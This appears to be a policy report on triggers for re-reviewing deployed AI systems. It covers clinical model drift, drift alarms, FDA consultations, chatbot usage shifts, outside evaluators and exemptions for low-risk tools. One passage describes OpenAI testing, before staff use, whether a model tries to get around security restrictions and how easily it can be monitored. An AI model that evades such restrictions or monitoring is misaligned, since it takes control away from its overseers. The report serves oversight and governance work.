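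Staff will almost certainly notice a jump of that size. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) measured slower changes in four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months. During that time, nobody altered the models, their alert thresholds or their intended uses.

The table gives two measures for each system. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are realistic. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low.

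| System | AUROC: before use | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | Calibration slope: before use | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

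In its first six months, the sepsis system ranked patients almost as well as it had before deployment, but its risk estimates were already becoming unreliable. Under the usual calibration equation, its later figures imply that patients given an 80% risk developed sepsis about 63% of the time, and patients given a 5% risk about 8% of the time. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed the problem late.

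Missing and late data were much more closely associated with the fall in calibration than patients' demographics were. In the sepsis and deterioration systems, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the model ran. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but it took 3 to 14 days to learn whether a patient had sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm an outpatient diagnosis. The rates at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had little association with the decline, so the hospital could not have relied on them to detect it.

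Some of the decline may have occurred because the alerts worked. If an alert prompts staff to treat a patient who then avoids intensive care, the prediction counts as wrong. Kopanitsa's data don't show which errors are such cases and which are real faults. The sample is also small, with four systems from one organisation. Missing data and poor calibration might look related only because both grew worse over time, although the main pooled analysis adjusted for time.

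The MRI study avoids the problem of successful predictions that look wrong, because the hospital first ran its model for 13 months without acting on the results. The AUROC still fell, from 0.65 in validation to 0.61. The model's most useful predictor had been whether the appointment record gave a reason for the scan. About 13–15% of appointments had no reason recorded in 2015–2019, but only 5–6% had none by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions. Better record-keeping may therefore have made the model's predictions worse.

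Other models have aged much better or much worse. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained each model on a single earlier year and tested it on 2018 patients in Hong Kong. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data, so using data nine years older made little difference to this measure. However, AUROC would not show a loss of calibration.

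By contrast, *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports a fall from 0.92 to 0.59 when researchers tested a model on patients from 2024. That test included only 60 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 0.70. Both studies used old records rather than deployed systems. Still, the results vary too much for anyone to sensibly base a review date on a general rate at which medical AI gets worse.

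### A shift that does little harm

A change in the data may have little effect on how well a model works. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* tested a model that predicts which claims an insurer will refuse. The model's PR-AUC, a measure of how well it finds refusals without too many false positives, fell from 0.881 over the first month to 0.777 over twelve months. But PR-AUC also falls when refusals become rarer, and the share of refused claims had dropped from 45% to 33%. AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. Monitoring PR-AUC alone would therefore have made the problem look much larger than it was.

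Results can also worsen while the inputs look the same. Suppose cancer specialists lower the temperature at which a patient needs urgent care. Callers to the triage line will describe the same fevers as before, but the agent's old advice will be wrong. A hospital that monitors only the mix of calls would miss this.

### How a drift alarm works

Suppose that at approval, 10% of calls to a triage line concern immunotherapy, whose side effects differ from those of chemotherapy. The hospital wants to know if that share rises. Because each week's figure varies by chance, it keeps a running total of the excess, known as a cumulative sum:

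S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is this week's percentage, μ is the normal level and k is an allowance for small variations. The total, S, starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of low weeks doesn't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit. The table shows seven weeks of invented data with μ = 10, k = 1 and a limit of 5.

| Week | Immunotherapy calls, x (%) | x − μ − k | Running total, S |
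|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 1 | 6 (alarm) |

Week 7 sets off the alarm although its own figure is unremarkable, because the excess has been building since week 4.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the weekly figures are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. With a limit of 5, the hospital would get a false alarm about every 69 weeks and would notice a lasting rise to 12% after about five weeks on average. With a limit of 8, it would get a false alarm about every six and a half years but would take about eight weeks on average to notice the same rise.

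A simpler rule would judge each week separately and raise an alarm when the figure exceeds about 14.7%, which would happen by chance only 1% of the time. This rule would take about 11 weeks on average to detect the rise to 12%. A cumulative sum with the same rate of false alarms would take about six.

The hospital will get more false alarms if it tracks many measures. Testing 20 of them every week means 1,040 tests a year, and at the 1% level about ten will give a false alarm. The hospital could cut this to one a year by testing at roughly the 0.1% level, but the simple rule would then take about a year to detect the rise in immunotherapy calls.

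Ten false alarms a year are tolerable if a nurse spends an hour on each, but not if each one reopens the whole approval. Someone should therefore respond to an alarm with a quick check, first for a broken data feed and then for mistakes in a sample of calls. A re-review should follow if the check finds more mistakes than the approval allowed for, or a kind of use that the approval didn't cover.

### The FDA's question about triggers

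Hospitals have little guidance on where to set such limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that many recommend monitoring but few specify clearly when to act or how often to review a system. In one of those reviews, 84% of frameworks for putting AI into use included planning, but only 24% included improvement after deployment.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) sought practical advice on measuring how AI medical devices perform in real use. It asked, "What triggers the need for additional assessments and more intensive evaluation?" It also asked how patterns of use affect performance over time. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The agency stressed that it was gathering views and not proposing policy.

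The following August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covered monitoring after approval. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Its approach to risk takes into account how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Under that approach, giving a device more authority to act on its own would raise its risk even if its accuracy stayed the same.

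*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that new AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency has also awarded a contract for tracking AI devices in use, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. It is unclear how much of this activity grew out of the 2025 request, and none of these steps requires anyone to re-review a device because its use has changed.

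### Emotional and medical use of chatbots

A shift in use is harder to define for a general-purpose chatbot, because people can ask it about anything from the first day. The best evidence comes from providers' own usage studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written with OpenAI, reports that the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up 5.7%. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were emotional.

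These shares are small, but at about 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is nearly 50 million messages. The number can also grow quickly while the share stays flat, so a trigger based only on percentages could miss a large increase in the number of vulnerable people who depend on a chatbot. Providers should set limits on both the share and the number.

OpenAI has changed its tests in response to emotional use, but it had not set a trigger for doing so in advance. Its remark about deeply personal advice came when it explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The company's inquiry into that update drew attention to the new use. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be over a million of its more than 800 million weekly users. The company then added emotional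 reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This was sensible, but OpenAI did not announce a level of emotional use that would require it to review a model already on the market.

For political persuasion, OpenAI relies even more on monitoring how people use its models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and look for violations after release. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments, but says its approach to assessing harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. If monitoring misses a propaganda campaign that uses a model, there may be no earlier test result showing the risk.

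### Opening a system to a wider audience

Giving a system to a wider audience changes its use, even if every setting stays the same. The study of insurance claims gives an idea of how much performance could drop. Researchers trained a model without any claims from 24 of the 123 healthcare providers, then tested it on those 24. The PR-AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.777 in the main test, where most claims came from providers in the training data. Refusal rates may differ between the two groups, which would affect the comparison. Even so, Duke would be wise to check its voice agent separately at each new location.

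A launch is an easier trigger for re-review than gradual drift, because somebody has to decide to launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, the company requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model. Before staff can use it outside isolation, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also installs filters meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, using the same setup as it would for a public release.

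OpenAI then uses evidence from staff use to decide whether to release the model. It reviews the alerts from that period, runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access as a result.

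The stages have two weaknesses as triggers. OpenAI makes the decisions itself, although its Safety Advisory Group may check them and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The stages are also very broad. A model that grows from a million public users to a billion stays in external deployment, and so does one that people start using as a therapist. A provider could add boundaries within this last stage by approving a release for a set number of users, much as an IRB limits how many people a study may enrol. OpenAI already sets a similar limit on some powerful models by offering them only to vetted researchers and security specialists.

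### Who can see the shift

The provider and the deployer usually see different parts of a change in use. The table shows what each might know when a hospital uses a hosted model.

| Shift | What the hospital can see | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Different people or inputs | Patients' ages, diagnoses and later outcomes | The wording of requests, if the contract allows it, but rarely the outcomes |
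| New purpose | What staff say they are doing, and any logs it keeps | Changes in topic across many customers |
| Greater scale or reliance | Staffing levels, and whether people still check the answers | The number of requests |
| More authority to act | The permissions it has granted | The model's commands, but not always what they control |

The hospital is therefore better placed to notice a change in its patients or a growing dependence on the system. The provider may be the first to notice that many customers are using the system for the same new purpose. A consumer chatbot often has no separate deployer, so the provider is probably the only one able to look for changes in use.

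Privacy rules and contracts limit what each side learns. A hospital may, for good reason, forbid the provider to store or read patients' conversations, and the provider then can't tell whether callers have started asking about a new drug. The provider may not tell the hospital what its other customers have experienced. Automated counting can help with the first problem. Chatterji and colleagues had software classify the messages, so no researcher had to read them. A contract could allow the same kind of counting for a hospital, with only totals leaving its systems, and could require each side to tell the other about a new use.

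Someone also has to be willing to share bad results. Lin and colleagues note that the organisation with the fullest data often has a stake in what an evaluation finds. Kopanitsa kept the four medical systems anonymous to protect the healthcare organisation's confidentiality, so another hospital running the same sepsis software can't learn from the study that its own alerts may need review.

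## Combining the triggers, and which systems can skip scheduled review

Each of the five triggers catches some problems and misses others.

| Trigger | Catches best | Often misses | Who must notice | How people can game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Slow decline, and small changes that add up | Faults that start just after a review | Nobody, since the date arrives anyway | Tidy the records first, or delay a risky update | Staff time when nothing is wrong |
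| Modification | Faults that come with a known change | Silent updates, and changes in the outside world | Whoever made the change | Call the change minor, or split it up | Tests for every release, and slower repairs |
| Capability | Dangerous new abilities | Ordinary mistakes, and abilities nobody tests for | The provider's testers | Test half-heartedly, or move the threshold | Experts and computing time |
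| Incident | Dangers that nobody foresaw | Harm that nobody traces back to the system | Staff, users or victims | Leave incidents unreported | Somebody may get hurt first |
| Use | New users, new purposes and growing reliance | Outdated advice, if the questions stay the same | The deployer, and sometimes the provider | Define the approved use very broadly | False alarms, and some loss of privacy |

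Combining triggers helps most when they depend on different people. Suppose one trigger misses 20% of problems and another misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 6% of problems will get past both. But if both triggers depend on the same provider's honesty, as many as 20% could get past both. *R-BED* applies this reasoning to safeguards, and tells evaluators to assume that two may fail together unless they have evidence otherwise.

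### One fault and five triggers

Suppose a cancer centre's triage agent takes 200 calls a day, 20 of them from patients on immunotherapy. On 1 March the provider changes how it routes calls between models. The agent then starts classifying some of these patients' diarrhoea as routine, although it can signal a dangerous side effect. The agent misjudges one in ten immunotherapy calls, or two a day.

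| Date | What happens | Trigger | Why no re-review follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The yearly review finds nothing wrong | Calendar | The fault doesn't exist yet |
| 1 March | The update changes the agent's decisions on 12 of 500 saved calls | Modification | The limit is 25 |
| 8 March | Tests find no new abilities | Capability | The agent has become worse, not more capable |
| 31 May | Staff have logged six minor triage errors this month, up from the usual four | Incident | The limit is eight |
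| 14 June | A new clinic has raised immunotherapy's share of calls to 15% for two weeks, and the drift alarm sounds | Use | A nurse checks 100 random calls and finds two mistakes, and the approval allows three |

The next yearly review, on 10 January, might catch the fault. By then the agent would have misjudged about 850 calls, because the new clinic raises the number of misjudged calls from two a day to three.

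Now suppose the hospital adds a rule that whoever checks an alarm must also look up the same group of callers in the records kept for the other triggers. In June, the nurse opens the March comparison and sees that five of the 12 changed decisions moved immunotherapy patients with diarrhoea from urgent to routine. Two of the errors logged in May were the same kind. The nurse starts a re-review after about 225 misjudged calls, even though the mistakes never crossed a limit.

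Combining the triggers works here because one person can see all the records. If the software team had kept the test results and the complaints office the error log, the nurse would probably have closed the alarm. Reading the 12 changed calls in March would have been even better, but staff who receive an update every few weeks won't always do that.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also combines several kinds of check. According to a diagram by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter tests at set trigger points, monitor the model once it is on the market, and repeat the full risk assessment before updating their report.

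### When outside evaluators should visit

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research centre GovAI, compared four options for timing outside evaluators' visits to the biggest AI developers.

Ad hoc visits happen whenever the developer and evaluators agree to them. They are easy to arrange and suit experiments. METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was ad hoc, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. But a developer may invite evaluators when it expects a good result and delay the visit otherwise.

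Periodic visits remove that choice. Evaluators can also check whether the company has fixed the problems they found last time. But the company can select documents or coach staff before a visit.

With event-based visits, scarce evaluators go where the risk has just changed, for example after a developer gives its agents more tools or discovers that a safeguard has failed. Only the developer can see most of these events, so the evaluators depend on it to report them.

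Unannounced visits are common in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. They give evaluators a better view of ordinary practice, but they might force a developer to pull staff off other work or even pause a large training run. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. The researchers also see less benefit in surprise where a company would find it hard to disguise a problem even with notice.

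They recommend continuous access, which would close the gaps between visits. A permanent team also doesn't have to relearn the systems each time, and can follow a repair until it works. In other industries, US regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The evaluators would publish reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations the developer had not yet dealt with.

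They concede several drawbacks. Evaluators would see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Their findings could also expose a cooperative company to lawsuits and bad publicity that a company without evaluators would avoid. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so permanent teams might take people away from testing models before release. Rotating staff would help keep the teams independent, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

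Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these costs. They base this judgement largely on other industries and two short assessments, since nobody has compared the options by experiment. They accept that continuous access may be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews give similar assurance. They expect such cases to be uncommon in the settings they studied, but these cases are probably very common among ordinary users of AI.

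### Matching the frequency to the risk

*R-BED*, by one independent researcher, is meant for a wider range of systems. It sorts each way a system could cause harm into one of four tiers and sets a separate review schedule for each tier, and all approvals expire.

| Tier | A person reviews the monitoring | Staff retest the safeguards | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
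| 2 | Monthly | Every three months | 180 days |
| 3 | Every three months | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

The tier depends mainly on how severe the harm could be without safeguards. It also depends on how many people are exposed, how well the safeguards have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly staff would notice a problem. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the system can't drop below tier 2, however good its safeguards are. The triage line would probably belong in tier 1, because a patient could be harmed before the hospital learned of the mistake. It would then need a new approval about four times a year.

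When an organisation doesn't have enough staff for every check, *R-BED* puts the highest tiers first but reserves some effort for random audits. It lists the checks that nobody could do instead of quietly moving them to a lower tier. Listing them seems wise, because otherwise a busy hospital could reduce its workload by reclassifying its systems as safer.

The intervals are illustrative, and no data support them. *R-BED* includes seven hypotheses that nobody has tested. One is that, for the same budget, the tiers prevent more harm than spreading checks evenly or concentrating on the most frequent problems. Another is that organisations can keep the necessary records at an acceptable cost.

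The range of intervals may also be too narrow. The longest approval lasts about four times as long as the shortest, which in the inspection model would suit a 16-fold difference in yearly harm if reviews cost the same. A cancer triage line and a tool that tidies up meeting notes surely differ by much more. Reviewing the notes tool every year makes sense only if the review is very cheap, and such a tool may not need scheduled review at all.

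### Does the research precedent apply to AI?

US regulators dropped annual review for most minimal-risk research partly to let boards concentrate on riskier studies. The same argument applies to AI, because a hospital committee that spends an hour on the notes tool has an hour less for the triage line. Routine reviews seem to have made little difference to the research, and boards still receive reports of changes and problems. However, the results from the veterans' hospitals don't settle whether ending the reviews was safe.

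Banking offers a second precedent. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their guidance on banks' mathematical models and removed the expectation of an annual review. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, banks may choose to keep the reviews for some models. But the new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI before they issue guidance on it. They were therefore not ready to treat these systems like older models, though they have not decided that the systems need an annual review.

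The duty to report changes is also a weaker substitute for annual review for AI systems than it is in research. An investigator who changes a study knows about the change, but a hospital that uses a hosted model may not know when the model has changed.

Scale also matters, because minimal risk describes the danger to each person. If bad advice harms one user in 100,000, a study with 300 participants will almost certainly harm nobody, but a chatbot with five million users would harm about 50 people. Usually nobody has to approve the chatbot's growth.

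Studies also end, while an AI tool may run until someone replaces it. A three-year survey that is exempt from annual review misses two reviews. If there is a 10% chance each year of an important change that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such change is 27% over three years and 65% over ten.

Finally, people in a study have usually signed a form that lists whom to contact if something goes wrong. Someone who receives bad advice from an AI system, or whose application it rejects, may not know that AI was involved, so reviewers can't rely on incident reports to reveal these problems.

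These objections don't apply equally to every system. A small tool on a fixed version, with a few trained users, is more like a minimal-risk survey than like a public chatbot. The research precedent is a reasonable guide for such tools, but a poor one for AI that is considered low-risk only because each conversation seems harmless.

### What an exemption would need

A system should be exempt from scheduled review only if its mistakes would be minor and easy to reverse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests criteria for the related decision of whether a system needs outside verification, including sensitive data, the system's freedom to act, and the number and vulnerability of the people affected. These criteria apply to each use separately, since the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening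 may need outside verification.

A low-risk system should then meet five conditions, which follow from the differences between AI and research.

A system that skips scheduled review needs a fixed version, so that the system in use is still the one that was approved. The surest way to do this is to run a saved copy on the organisation's own computers. An organisation that uses a hosted snapshot should also regularly rerun a small set of saved questions, in case the provider has changed something else.

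To skip scheduled review, a system must have limits on its use. The approval should state the system's purpose, its users, the tools it can reach and a maximum number of people. Exceeding any of these limits would end the exemption.

For incident reports to work, users must be able to recognise a mistake and know where to report it, and somebody must read the reports. The organisation can test this by planting a few obvious errors and counting how many are reported.

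A provider's contract should require it to give notice before an update, and one named employee should be responsible for declaring changes made inside the organisation.

The last condition is that the owner return a short form each year confirming the version, the number of users, any new purposes or tools, and any complaints. Ohio State's similar form for research took staff about nine minutes to screen. If the owner doesn't return the form, the exemption should lapse.

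The confirmation is a kind of scheduled review, but a much cheaper one. Suppose a hidden problem arises every two years on average and does $2,000 of harm a year. Under the inspection model, a $5,000 review would then be worth doing about every three years. A $500 confirmation would be worth doing every year if it found problems just as reliably, but it probably wouldn't, because the owner fills in the form.

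Random audits would help catch wrong confirmations. Suppose an organisation has 200 exempt systems and a tenth of the confirmations are wrong. If it audits 20 systems at random, it has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one wrong confirmation. It could then look more closely at the rest.

The table applies the conditions to two invented systems. A library uses a model to draft descriptions of old photographs, and an archivist corrects each one before publication. A supermarket offers its three million customers a chatbot that suggests recipes.

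| Condition | Library's photograph tool | Supermarket's recipe chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Yes: a saved copy on the library's server | No: an alias that the provider updates |
| Bounded use | Yes: 12 staff and one archive | No: customers can ask it anything |
| Working incident reports | Yes: archivists see every draft and log serious errors | Doubtful: a customer who falls ill may not suspect the recipe |
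| Duty to declare changes | Yes: one named archivist | No: the contract doesn't require notice |
| Yearly confirmation | Easy to complete and check | The supermarket can't say what has changed |

The library's tool qualifies for an exemption from scheduled review. It may describe a photograph wrongly, but someone can correct the entry, and a full yearly review would probably find little that the archivists had missed. The exemption should end if the library lets the public ask the tool questions or publishes drafts without checking them.

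The recipe chatbot should keep its scheduled review because some customers have dangerous allergies and others may ask for advice on extreme diets. Fixing the version and negotiating notice of updates would be well worth doing, but the supermarket would still have three million users and receive few reliable reports of any harm.

### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

Anyone who works with a system or is affected by it should be able to report that a trigger has fired. A named person outside the team that runs the system should then have to answer in writing within a few days. If they don't, the re-review should start automatically. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that organisations list in advance the changes that require new evidence, such as a new model, patient population or workflow. A list like this reduces arguments about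 whether a particular change counts.

The person in charge may refuse a re-review because it would be expensive or embarrassing, so someone else needs the power to overrule them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, at a large developer, evaluators should take serious concerns to a senior safety employee and then to the board or another oversight body. If the company's own oversight fails, they think particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government body. In a hospital, the patient safety officer could overrule the department that runs the agent, with an appeal to the board.

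A company can also obstruct a re-review by withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes an arbitration authority that could settle such disputes with binding decisions. That authority could reasonably rule on refused re-reviews too. Evaluators could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so a company could not pass by withholding records. A protected fund would pay for retesting and work after incidents, and neither the companies that paid into it nor the original evaluators could veto that work. Most of these arrangements don't exist yet, so for now organisations have to write similar rights into their contracts.

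A re-review can be narrow if the organisation knows what its evidence depends on. Under *R-BED*, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the parts of the system it relies on and how heavily it relies on each. If a test relies heavily on the model, staff must repeat it after a minor update to the model, and a major update invalidates the old result. If the test hardly depends on the model, someone only needs to confirm that the result still holds, even after a major update. If a test has no list, staff must repeat it after anything larger than a tiny change.

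This saves a lot of work, but it depends on someone listing the connections correctly. *R-BED* also leaves organisations to set their own limit on the total effect of many tiny changes. Crossing that limit should lead to a wide re-review, even if every narrow review has gone well. Reviewers should also be free to widen a narrow review if they find something unexpected.

In most cases the system can stay in use during the re-review, but the organisation shouldn't expand it. *R-BED* takes this approach when evidence needs retesting, letting the old result support existing use until a deadline but not any new powers. If the system has already caused serious harm, or if a safeguard fails a test and nothing else protects the public from the fault, the organisation should stop the system before investigating.

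Often it can stop only the dangerous part. In the June example, the hospital could send all 30 or so immunotherapy calls a day straight to nurses and let the agent handle the rest. It would also need to deal with the calls the agent had already misjudged. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* calls for organisations to reconsider past decisions when the evidence behind them turns out to be wrong. Here that would mean searching about 2,260 immunotherapy calls since 1 March for patients who mentioned diarrhoea, and ringing back those the agent had wrongly told not to worry.
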